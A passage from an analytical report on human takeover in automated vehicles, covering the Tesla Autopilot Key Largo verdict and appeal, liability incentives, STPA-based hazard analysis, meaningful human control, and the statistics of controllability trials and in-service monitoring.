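- Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed about 48 metres to stop, so the alert came too late even for a driver who reacted instantly.

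Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had aired a commercial stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", an unusually frank description of a moral crumple zone. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the commercial. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving but expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. People look at their phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have picked up his phone without Autopilot. The victims' lawyers replied that they only had to show Tesla was a substantial cause, and that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. Their other expert, Alan Moore, argued that Tesla could have prevented the crash by confining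 Autopilot to suitable roads or by disabling it for a week after three forced disengagements. The record of McGee's forced disengagements is the strongest evidence against Tesla, since it means the company had data showing that McGee himself was not supervising the car.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee, the driver, and 33 per cent to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the result as a warning that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, so the warning rests on one case out of three. The jury blamed the driver more than Tesla, as the experiments would predict, but it blamed Tesla more than most participants in those experiments blamed the manufacturer.

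The parties agreed before trial that McGee was better able than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. The jury could still hold Tesla liable because product-liability law also covers what the manufacturer could have done years earlier.

The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of this. It also owed $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the victims separately. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that Florida law allows no punitive damages here, or at most three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million.

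Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The victims' side told the court that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal could still change how responsibility is divided.

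### A proposed rule for shared driving

A jury can weigh all the circumstances, but a trial is slow, expensive and hard to predict. William Widen, a law professor, and Phil Koopman proposed a simpler approach in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). The law would treat the automation as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would be liable, and victims would not have to prove a software defect.

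The "awkward middle" is the period in which the car steers but a human has to supervise or take over. Widen and Koopman would keep responsibility with the manufacturer after an alert until the human has had a reasonable time to respond, with about ten seconds as the starting point. In Key Largo, the alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, so it would not have shifted responsibility to McGee. A court could still have found him negligent for pressing the accelerator while looking for his phone.

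A fixed period is easy to apply and gives manufacturers a clear reason to warn drivers early. But no single period suits every driver, so courts would probably have to allow exceptions. Manufacturers may also object that the rule makes them liable for drivers who ignore a Level 2 system's instructions. This objection is stronger if the car monitors its driver well and stops when they are not paying attention.

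### How liability affects design

Liability rules also influence what manufacturers build. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system costs $100 per car and prevents one crash, causing $10 million of harm, for every 50,000 cars. It prevents $200 of harm per car, so it is worth installing. In general, a manufacturer that considers only liability will install a safeguard if

cost per car < share of harm it pays × harm prevented per car

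If the manufacturer pays for all the harm, the safeguard saves it $200 per car. If it pays for a third, it saves $67, less than the safeguard costs. If the driver is liable for everything, the manufacturer saves nothing. A company that does not bear the cost of a failed handover therefore has less reason to prevent it. Punitive damages can make up for the manufacturer's small share of liability, but juries award them too rarely for a company to plan around them.

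Drivers also need incentives, because some would take less care if they never had to pay for a crash. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A driver can easily leave a dropped phone on the floor, but only the manufacturer can change when an alarm sounds or where the system works. Splitting responsibility, as the Florida jury did, gives both a reason to prevent crashes, although each has less reason than if it bore the whole cost.

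Tesla argues the opposite, that liability on this scale will lead manufacturers to abandon features that save lives. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla in the appeal (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which also has an interest in the outcome, replied that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

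Tesla's argument has some merit in theory, because a manufacturer that pays for the crashes a feature causes, but receives nothing for those it prevents, may withhold a feature that would save lives overall. However, the victims' case was mainly that Tesla should have monitored drivers better and limited where Autopilot could be used. A manufacturer can respond to that by improving the feature instead of removing it.

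Evidence from other industries supports both sides. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that US manufacturers with higher liability costs spent more on product research, but that innovation fell where those costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that innovation in some medical implants dropped sharply after lawsuits in the early 1990s made it much riskier to supply materials for them. Many of those suppliers earned little from implants and could leave the market, whereas a carmaker that wants to sell automation cannot avoid the handover problem so easily.

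Research on motorists is also divided. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 10 per cent in US states whose no-fault insurance laws limited drivers' liability, but David Loughran (2001), at the RAND Corporation, found no clear effect on accidents.

These studies examine the general effect of liability, not the design of handovers. The Tesla case offers little direct evidence because the company faced several pressures at once. Tesla strengthened Autopilot's driver monitoring in December 2023, after NHTSA's investigation and during the Benavides lawsuit, but 20 months before the verdict.

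## Checking a design on paper

Engineers can examine a handover while the system still consists of diagrams, task lists and timings, whereas courts and regulators often examine it only after an accident. Checking on paper costs far less than a recall. It can show that people will fail at the task, although passing the check does not prove that they will succeed.

The following procedure combines steps from several published methods, none of which contains all of them. The combination itself is untested.

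1. List every hazardous event that a person has to control. Write down who must prevent the harm in each phase, such as normal operation, the handover and the period after it.
2. Find the last moment at which that person's action would still prevent the harm, and the first usable sign of trouble before it.
3. Check each condition of control separately: noticing, understanding, knowing what to do, having time, and having the means and authority.
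4. Estimate how often a competent, attentive person in that position would prevent the harm. Compare the estimate with the success rate that the safety analysis assumes.
5. If the estimate is too low, treat the event as one the person cannot control. Give the job to someone or something that can do it, or change the design. Then repeat the check, because the change may create new hazardous events.
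6. Record the assumptions and the evidence in the safety case.

The estimate in step 4 is an upper limit because real people are not always attentive. Suppose 90 per cent of attentive drivers would prevent a crash, but drivers are attentive only 80 per cent of the time and never prevent it when inattentive. The success rate is then 72 per cent. Better driver monitoring cannot make the design safe if even attentive people would usually fail. Even if they would succeed, engineers still have to find out how real users perform.

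### Three events worked through

These examples use illustrative numbers and the takeover times assumed earlier, with a median of 2.5 seconds.

The silent failure is the earlier worked example, in which a Level 2 car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) does not detect a stationary vehicle 120 m ahead. The driver has 2.1 seconds to start braking, and 37 per cent of drivers would do so in time.

In the announced exit, a Level 3 car approaches the end of a motorway at the same speed. Its map shows where the motorway ends, and the car requests a takeover 900 m, or 30 seconds, beforehand. If the driver does not respond, the car stops by itself, braking at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 112.5 m, so the car must start braking about 26 seconds after the request.

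In the remote case, a driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. The company relies on a remote operator to brake if the shuttle doesn't. Braking at 8 m/s² takes about 6 m, so someone must start braking within 1.4 seconds. But the operator's picture is 0.3 seconds old, and a command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the shuttle.

time left for the operator = available time − picture delay − command delay

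The operator has about 0.9 seconds.

| Step | Silent detection failure | Announced exit from the motorway | Remote operator with a delayed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prevent the harm | Driver | Car until the takeover, driver afterwards | Remote operator |
| First usable sign | Stationary vehicle comes into view | Takeover request | Pedestrian appears on the screen |
| Time to act | 2.1 s | 26 s | 0.9 s |
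| Noticing | Only if watching the road | Sound and message | Only if watching this shuttle |
| Understanding | May expect the car to brake | Message gives the reason | Pedestrian appears 3 m further away than they are |
| Knowing what to do | Brake | Steer and control the speed | Brake |
| Means and authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the connection works |
| Attentive people who act in time | 37% | Nearly all, but little data | 2% |
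| Decision | Driver cannot control it. Car must detect the vehicle and brake, or drive more slowly | Driver may take over, but car must stop if they don't | Operator cannot control it. Shuttle must brake by itself |
| Evidence to record | Detection tests, sight distances | Takeover times, tests of the automatic stop | Braking tests, longest delay |

Even with no connection delay, only about 12 per cent of operators would brake the shuttle in time. If the shuttle slowed to 13 km/h, about 90 per cent would brake in time even with the delay. The operator can still advise a stationary shuttle, so the decision applies only to this event.

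In the simulator experiment on planned takeovers described earlier, the slowest of 26 drivers took 25.75 seconds, so all of them would have been in time for the announced exit. With 95 per cent confidence, this result shows only that at least 89 per cent of drivers would succeed. The design is still acceptable because the car stops if nobody responds. However, a stationary car at the end of a motorway is a new hazardous event because other vehicles may run into it, so the engineers must add it to the list and check it too.

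### Finding wrong actions and wrong beliefs

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, gives engineers a systematic way to find out how a person's part in a system could go wrong. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state, as a driver does when steering a car and watching where it goes. Controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

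Analysts using STPA do not assume that something must break before an accident can happen. As *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains, parts that all work correctly can still interact in an unsafe way. The analysis has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows every controller, its commands and its feedback.
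3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The examples apply them to a driver who supervises a Level 2 car and has to brake when necessary.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The driver does not brake for a stationary vehicle |
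| Given when it causes a hazard | The driver brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver brakes when a crash is already unavoidable |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | The driver releases the brake in the belief that the car is braking again |

The fourth step matters most for this failure because it requires analysts to consider what the person believed. A driver who fails to brake may not have seen the obstacle, or may have seen it and expected the car to brake. A louder reminder to watch the road helps only in the first case. In the second, the driver needs to know that the car has missed the obstacle, but the car cannot warn them about something it has not detected. It could continuously display what it has detected, but the driver would then have about two seconds to compare the display with the road.

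Engineers then change the design and repeat the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an example in which engineers could add an automatic warning because pilots may be unreliable at checking distances. The warning becomes part of the control structure and needs the same analysis, since it might come too late, or so often that pilots ignore it.

Timing problems can be especially hard to fix when a person supervises a much faster machine, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out in a discussion of AI. If a faulty program deletes a file every hundredth of a second and its supervisor needs two seconds to notice and press stop, the program will delete 200 files even if the supervisor does everything right.

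STPA can be useful early in a design or for a system already in operation, but it does not estimate how often a person will fail. Analysts using it may correctly conclude that a driver could brake too late. They need the timing estimate from steps 2 and 4 of the checking procedure to learn whether this would happen to one driver in a hundred or to nearly all of them.

### Who does the task and who keeps it safe

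Monkhouse found another weakness in the usual way of applying STPA to cars. Analysts tend to put the driver at the top of the diagram, as an operator who gives orders to the automation. This works for tasks such as choosing a route, but not for steering, because the driver and the car may both be turning the wheel.

Her version of the method, Shared Control STPA, divides driving into tasks such as staying in lane and avoiding obstacles. For each task, engineers write down who performs it, who monitors it, and who keeps the vehicle safe during it. The answers may differ, as when a Level 2 car steers while the driver monitors the steering and keeps the vehicle safe.

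Monkhouse tried this on Highway Assist, an Alfa Romeo system that keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead. The driver remains mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles and noticing lane closures. All of these tasks can require steering, so the driver and the car can work against each other. For example, the car may steer to stay in the middle of its lane while the driver steers around something that has fallen off the vehicle in front.

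She identified 18 unsafe actions, eight involving steering and ten involving braking. One was braking too late after the car has asked the driver to take over, for which she suggested several causes:

- The driver has never experienced a takeover request before and is startled.
- The driver has stopped paying attention and needs time to decide whether to brake or change lane.
- The car issues the request late or not at all.
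- The request appears only on the instrument panel, where bright sunlight makes it invisible.

Only the first two concern the driver's performance. An analysis that blamed every late response on inattention would miss the others.

Another of her scenarios shows how an attentive driver can form a wrong belief. The driver sees an object far ahead, feels the steering wheel move and assumes the car is steering around the object. But the car has not detected the object and is only correcting its position in the lane.

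Engineers can turn such scenarios into requirements. Monkhouse found that a small accidental movement of the wheel might switch off the assistance. She therefore suggested specifying how strongly and for how long a driver must steer to cancel it, and making it obvious at all times whether the system is steering.

She also added questions about how long people take to interpret an event, choose a response and carry it out. These prompt analysts to consider time but do not establish how many seconds these steps take. She left open what information remote operators would need and whether their viewing angle would make it harder to judge distances.

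The evidence that Monkhouse's method works better than ordinary STPA is inconclusive. She carried out most of the case studies herself, and acknowledges that the results may be due more to her 25 years in the industry than to the method. She compared her analysis of lane centring with an earlier one by other researchers and found differences, but could not determine what caused them.

She also asked engineers at Oxbotica, which develops self-driving software, to fill in the responsibility table for their own system, and their answers differed. They may have known different things about the system, or the method may not give consistent results. The disagreement was worth discovering in either case, because engineers who cannot agree on who keeps the vehicle safe have probably not given its operator a clear duty.

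### Matching responsibility to ability

Once engineers know who has each duty, they can ask whether it is reasonable. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for this, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend to AI systems in general:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority to do only what they are able to do. Ability includes skill, information, suitable tools and enough time. The shuttle operator has the authority to brake but can do so in time in only 2 per cent of cases, so making the operator responsible for preventing the collision breaks this rule. The company has to increase the operator's ability, for instance by slowing the shuttle, or give the responsibility to someone else. A larger stop button or a more senior job title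 for the operator would not help.

Nobody can measure responsibility and ability on the same scale and subtract one from the other, so the rule works better as a prompt for thinking about a design than as a calculation. It is also too strict about authority if taken literally. An emergency stop button that helps in one emergency out of ten is worth having if pressing it is safe, though it would be a mistake to count on it in the other nine.

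For Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the rule is part of a broader idea called meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. They build on two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands both what it can do and what is morally at stake. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn these conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

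- The system has a moral operational design domain, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities.
- The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Investigators can trace what the AI does to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

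These properties raise questions that a timing calculation leaves out. The shuttle may be technically able to drive past a school at 36 km/h, but the company still has to decide whether it should. The last property gives engineers a reason to record design decisions, so that after an accident investigators can find out who chose the alarm threshold and why.

The researchers also apply the properties to recruitment, where there is less time pressure. A manager with the final say over hiring may simply sign off the software's recommendations without assessing the candidates. That manager has the authority to reject a bad recommendation but little ability to notice one.

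Meaningful human control does not guarantee that anyone can prevent a particular accident. Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, who may be a designer. An engineer could understand exactly why the shuttle will hit a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, and accept responsibility for that design, even though nobody could stop the shuttle in time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set no minimum success rate. In their view, deciding whether a system stays within its moral domain takes judgement in context rather than a yes-or-no check.

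### Duties of people further away

The person who must act in an emergency depends on people who did their jobs months or years earlier. Ryan and colleagues, at the University of York, developed diagrams that show these dependencies. They connect each person, organisation or AI system to its tasks and to the things those tasks produce, such as warnings or training data. Analysts then use guidewords to ask what could go wrong with each task:

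- It is insufficient or only partly done.
- The wrong person has it.
- The person who has it is overloaded.
- Two people have it, and may get in each other's way.
- Nobody does it.
- It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It is done incorrectly.

In a simple example, an AI system watches for pedestrians and warns a safety driver, who uses the warning to decide when to intervene. If the warning is late, the driver may intervene late too. Analysts can then follow the connections back to the people who developed the detection software and assessed its risks. In their diagram of the Tempe crash, Ryan and colleagues connected the late warning to Uber's inadequate risk analysis, so the safety driver appears as one of several contributors to the crash.

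They also analysed a medical tool before it was used with patients. The tool predicts whether someone with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation, along with the features of the patient's data that influenced it most. Using the guidewords, they found several possible problems, including gaps in the training data, undetected bugs in the software tools and explanations too ambiguous to be useful.

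The proposed remedies included better checks by the developers, but many relied on the doctor to discuss the result with the patient, study the explanation or give priority to clinical expertise. Ryan and colleagues noticed that these tasks could overload the doctor and lengthen consultations. A tool meant to support the doctor might therefore increase the risk the doctor bears.

This can happen in any safety analysis. Each remedy looks reasonable by itself, and analysts can always give another task to the person at the end of the process. Three extra one-minute checks use up 30 per cent of a ten-minute appointment. Engineers should add up all of a person's duties before giving them a new one, and test the busiest realistic situation as well as the average one.

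The York diagrams show who has a duty and what it depends on, but not whether that person can carry out the duty in time. The Tempe analysis was also done in hindsight, and no incident has yet tested the predictions about the diabetes tool. Ryan and colleagues leave to future work how much each contributor affects the outcome.

### Why average influence is not enough

It would be convenient to have a single number for how much control a person has. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model, described earlier, provides a number, but for something slightly different. It gives the human's share of causal responsibility for a choice X as

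H(X|Y) / H(X)

The entropy H(X) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible choices, where p is the probability of each choice. H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once the machine's recommendation Y is known.

Suppose a machine recommends "go" and "stop" equally often, and its supervisor follows nine out of ten recommendations of each kind.

| | Supervisor chooses go | Supervisor chooses stop |
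|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends go | 45% | 5% |
| Machine recommends stop | 5% | 45% |

Overall, the supervisor chooses "go" half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The supervisor's share is therefore 47 per cent. If the supervisor followed 99 per cent of the recommendations, the share would be 8 per cent.

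Now suppose that one decision in 1,000 is an emergency in which the machine wrongly recommends "go", and the supervisor behaves as before in the other 999. The share is 0.472 if the supervisor overrides the machine in every emergency, and 0.469 if the supervisor never has time to do so. The first supervisor prevents every accident and the second prevents none, but their shares are almost the same because emergencies are too rare to affect the average much.

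A large share also does not show that the supervisor makes good decisions. Someone who overrules one recommendation in ten at random has the same 47 per cent share as someone who overrules only the wrong ones, if wrong recommendations are equally common for "go" and "stop".

Douer and Meyer's own results support this. In their weapon example, a rational human's share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at distinguishing targets from other objects. When the two were equally good, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were highly capable and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor. The human had more influence when both were poor because the machine's advice was less worth following.

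Because the model leaves out time, it gives the same result for a machine that must wait for approval and one that goes ahead unless a human stops it. The difference can be critical in an emergency, because if the human is too slow, the first machine does nothing and the second one fires.

The ResQu model can still help engineers compare designs and find approval steps that change almost nothing. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a full tank is empty. If the operator flushes that tank, the remaining milk is ruined.

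The researchers calculated that an alert was correct 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time. They could also inspect the tank, but this took 15 minutes and cost 750 shekels in delayed production. Flushing a tank that still contained milk cost 5,040 shekels on average.

Even when an operator suspects that an alert is false, there is only a 0.22 per cent chance that it is. The expected cost of flushing is therefore about 11 shekels, compared with almost 750 for an inspection. A rational operator always obeys the alert, so H(X|Y) and the operator's share of responsibility are both zero.

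The researchers then described an accident of this kind to five people at the factory. A control room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held the operator wholly or largely responsible. Five people are too few to show how common such views are, but their disagreement fits the experiments on blame described earlier.

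The operator's share was zero, yet this accident was preventable. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and pointed out that the operator could have called him. That does not mean the operator should have called. At the cost of delay the researchers used, 50 shekels a minute, calling about every suspicious alert would be worthwhile only if each call took less than about 14 seconds. A better design would show on the screen when someone last filled each tank, so the operator could check with almost no delay.

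### What to record in the safety case

When a design relies on a person, the safety case should state the assumptions behind that decision precisely enough for someone else to challenge them. "The driver will intervene" is too vague. A useful entry for the motorway exit would give the speed, the warning time, the type of takeover request and the success rate the analysis needs. It would also cite the evidence for that rate, describe what the car does if nobody responds, and list the changes that would make the entry invalid.

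Monkhouse suggests a structure for this part of the safety case. The main claim is that accidents caused by shared control do not happen. Three further claims support it:

- The analysis has found the unsafe actions and the scenarios that could lead to them.
- The safety requirements deal with all of these.
- Tests based on the scenarios show that the system behaves safely.

The first of these is the hardest to establish, because analysts cannot prove that they have thought of everything. A validation engineer at Oxbotica found the overall structure realistic but thought that separating shared-control requirements from the rest was somewhat artificial.

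Engineers must also repeat the check when the system changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to analyse advanced AI models. One hazard it lists is that the safeguards no longer match what a model can do. One constraint it proposes is that the system must detect such a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle.

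The same principle applies to cars. If a software update raised the maximum speed of the Level 2 car in the silent failure example from 108 to 126 km/h, the driver's duty and the manual's instructions would stay the same, but the share of drivers who would brake in time for a vehicle visible from 120 m would fall from 37 to 8 per cent.

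## Testing with people, monitoring in service and redesigning

Engineers can estimate on paper how many attentive people could prevent the harm. To find out how many customers actually would, they have to put people in the situation without warning and count how many succeed.

### Setting up a trial

Test participants should resemble the people who will use the system. In *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) explore how regulators could test the interaction between drivers and automation before approving a car. They point out that licence holders differ widely in age, skill and experience with automation, and that a trial with only weaker drivers could give different results from one with average drivers. In a code of practice, EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, asks developers whether an elderly or suddenly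 unwell driver could still control a failure.

Suppose only 60 per cent of the oldest tenth of drivers can handle a failure, while 99 per cent of the other drivers can. A trial of 20 people that happens to include none of that oldest group has an 82 per cent chance of finding no problem. If older people will drive the car, engineers need to test enough of them to judge their results separately.

Participants also need time to start relying on the automation. According to Westerhuis and colleagues, drivers' understanding of a new system changes easily at first but later becomes hard to correct, and confident drivers tend to forget the system's limits. An afternoon's trial shows only how newcomers respond, so engineers can also recruit people who have driven with a similar system for months.

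The first failure should surprise participants, so each person can be tested on it only once. *How Can I Trust You?* tested 40 drivers without telling them about the system's limitations. Each driver completed three drives of about 15 minutes, and the automation failed near the beginning or end of the last one.

Engineers should test mild failures as well as severe ones. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined how drivers responded to 28 failure conditions. Their response times were longer and more variable when failures were less severe, although they usually had more margin left when they took over. A secondary listening task delayed them further.

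Before the trial, engineers must decide what counts as coping. "No collision" is too lenient a standard if a driver avoids one obstacle by swerving in front of another car. Westerhuis and colleagues cite findings that driving is least safe about 10 to 20 seconds after a takeover and can take up to a minute to settle, so engineers should keep measuring for at least a minute. They should also decide in advance which results to exclude. If they discard a result because the participant fell asleep, the trial no longer covers sleepy drivers.

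Regulators have no agreed limit for how slow a takeover may be. Westerhuis and colleagues contrast this with drink-driving, where lawmakers could base a limit on the measured link between blood alcohol and crash risk. A US study measured that link by comparing about 6,000 people involved in collisions with more than 7,000 others.

In a technical report on takeover tests, ISO (2020) describes the choice of location as a trade-off between realism and safety. On a public road, engineers need a way to prevent a crash if the participant doesn't.

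### Twenty successes out of twenty

The best-known rule for such trials comes from RESPONSE 3, a project funded by the European Commission that wrote a code of practice for driver assistance. Manufacturers follow the code voluntarily. *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018) explains that the code concentrates on controllability because the safety argument for driver assistance usually relies ultimately on the driver, who must therefore be able to overrule a malfunctioning system. The annexes to *Code of Practice ADAS* (2009) include advice on reducing a long list of hazardous situations to a manageable number and on running tests with participants.

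Under the rule, engineers test 20 people in a situation, and all 20 must meet the pass criterion. If each person has the same probability p of succeeding, the chance that n people all succeed is pⁿ. The lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 people, p is 0.861, so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of comparable drivers would cope. As many as one driver in seven could still fail. Demonstrating a higher success rate with the same confidence requires many more participants.

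| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Participants needed if nobody fails | Participants needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

ISO 26262 accepts 20 successes out of 20 as evidence for class C2. C2 means that at least 90 per cent of drivers can avoid the harm, but the trial shows only that at least 86 per cent can. For C1, the standard acknowledges that a trial may not be feasible because it would need so many people.

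The shortfall matters most for severe events. Suppose a steering failure that could kill someone occurs once in 100,000 hours, and a million cars each drive 400 hours a year. Drivers will face 4,000 such failures a year. If 99 per cent cope, there will be 40 crashes, but if only 86 per cent cope, there will be about 560. A trial with 20 successes cannot rule out the higher figure. A manufacturer that wants to rely on drivers in such a case needs hundreds of surprised participants or other strong evidence. Otherwise it should rate the event C3 and design the car accordingly.

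A small trial is better at exposing a bad design than at confirming a good one. A design that 80 per cent of drivers can handle has only a 1 per cent chance of passing, but one that 95 per cent can handle will still fail about two times in three. This gives a company a reason to repeat a failed trial with new participants, which weakens the evidence. A design that 86 per cent can handle has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single trial, but a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one of five. The company should therefore report every trial, including those it ran before changing the design.

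Engineers also cannot reach 299 by testing 15 people 20 times each, because the results from one person are not independent of each other and only the first failure surprises that person.

Westerhuis and colleagues propose a different calculation for measurements such as a safety score. Engineers choose a threshold τ and a small tolerance δ before collecting data, then test whether the average score μ is above τ − δ, which would show that the system is not meaningfully less safe than the threshold. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, engineers would need between 156 and 397 tests, depending on how much risk of a wrong verdict they accept. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require between 620 and 1,580. This method suits questions about typical performance, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to rely on people in an emergency, because a good average can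 hide a few people who respond far too late.

### Participants who expect a failure

Someone who knows the automation is about to fail watches for the failure and keeps their hands and feet ready. They have already done much of the noticing and understanding that takes time in an ordinary drive, and they do not wait for the car to act.

In the Volvo experiments described earlier, 28 per cent of drivers hit an obstacle that the car ignored. If passing a trial of 20 people requires that none of them hit the obstacle, a design with that failure rate would pass about once in 700 attempts. If the engineers told participants that an obstacle would appear, and 99 per cent of them then avoided it, the same design would pass about four times in five.

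Testing more drivers does not correct the bias caused by forewarning them. If 299 forewarned drivers all succeed, engineers have good evidence only about forewarned drivers. Some participants will expect trouble even without a warning, because something usually happens in a driving experiment. Engineers can ask participants afterwards whether they expected a failure, and report the results of those who did separately.

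*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* estimates from simulations that drivers have at least about a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the road before they take over. A C1 rating, which requires that at least 99 per cent of drivers can avoid harm, would therefore be right for such failures only if real drivers did about as well as the most optimistic estimate.

### Comparing two forms of shared steering

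Trials can also compare designs. In their 2026 simulator study, George and colleagues tested two ways for a driver and a car to share the steering:

- With haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels what the car intends and can continuously correct it.
- With traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver turns the wheel with more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, the automation gives way. It starts to take over again once the driver has applied less than that for a second.

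The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and could steer but had no pedals. Each participant completed one manual trial and four trials with each form of automation, and each trial lasted about 103 seconds. The failure was the one described earlier, in which the car steers towards a motorcyclist.

Shared control did better on several measures. Each difference is in standard deviations, which show its size relative to the normal variation between trials.

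| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer |
| Greatest force the driver applied | 0.57 higher |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 lower |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 lower |

George and colleagues found no clear difference between shared and traded control in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation worked against each other. They counted a response as starting when the driver's force opposed the car's under shared control, but when authority passed to the driver under traded control. Some of the difference in reaction time and takeovers may therefore come from the way responses were measured.

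After each trial, the participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they felt, how responsible they felt and how well they and the car understood each other. Exploratory comparisons suggested that shared control gave them a stronger sense of control. They rated their responsibility highly under both forms of control, with no significant difference between the two.

These ratings were only weakly linked to behaviour. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships, and the data supported one, that participants felt less understood by the car when they had to work against its steering. Contrary to another prediction, participants reported more control in trials where they reacted more slowly. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that drivers have control by asking whether they feel in control.

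The study supports keeping drivers involved in the steering, but it is not a controllability trial. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from a university and knew that the automation might fail. Each drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials. George and colleagues used simple versions of both systems, without warnings or takeover requests, and present their results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method.

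### Monitoring a system in service

Cars on the road can provide far more data than a trial. In the fleet of a million cars described above, 299 steering failures would occur in about four weeks. But customers would bear the risk, so monitoring should test a claim that already has good evidence rather than replace the trial.

A useful log records each takeover request, whether and when the person responded, and what they did. It also records near misses and sudden braking or steering by the driver. Engineers also need to know how often people used the system, because that determines whether 50 late responses is many or few.

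As with a trial, the company should decide beforehand which results would count against the design. Suppose the safety case assumes that drivers answer 99 per cent of takeover requests within ten seconds. Among 5,000 requests, about 50 late answers would be expected. Eighty would be strong evidence that the assumption is wrong, and the company should then restrict or change the system without waiting for a crash.

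Silent failures are harder to count because the system does not detect them. If the driver also misses the failure and no crash follows, the log may show an uneventful trip. In the simulator experiment *Under pressure*, six drivers resumed manual control after the car's turn signals stopped working without warning, and nine did so after an announced failure, a difference that was not statistically significant. A log of takeovers would have missed most drivers in either case. Engineers can look for silent failures by replaying recorded sensor data through newer software and checking for hazards that the car did not respond to at the time.

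Several changes can undermine the original evidence:

- Drivers respond more slowly after months of use than in their first week.
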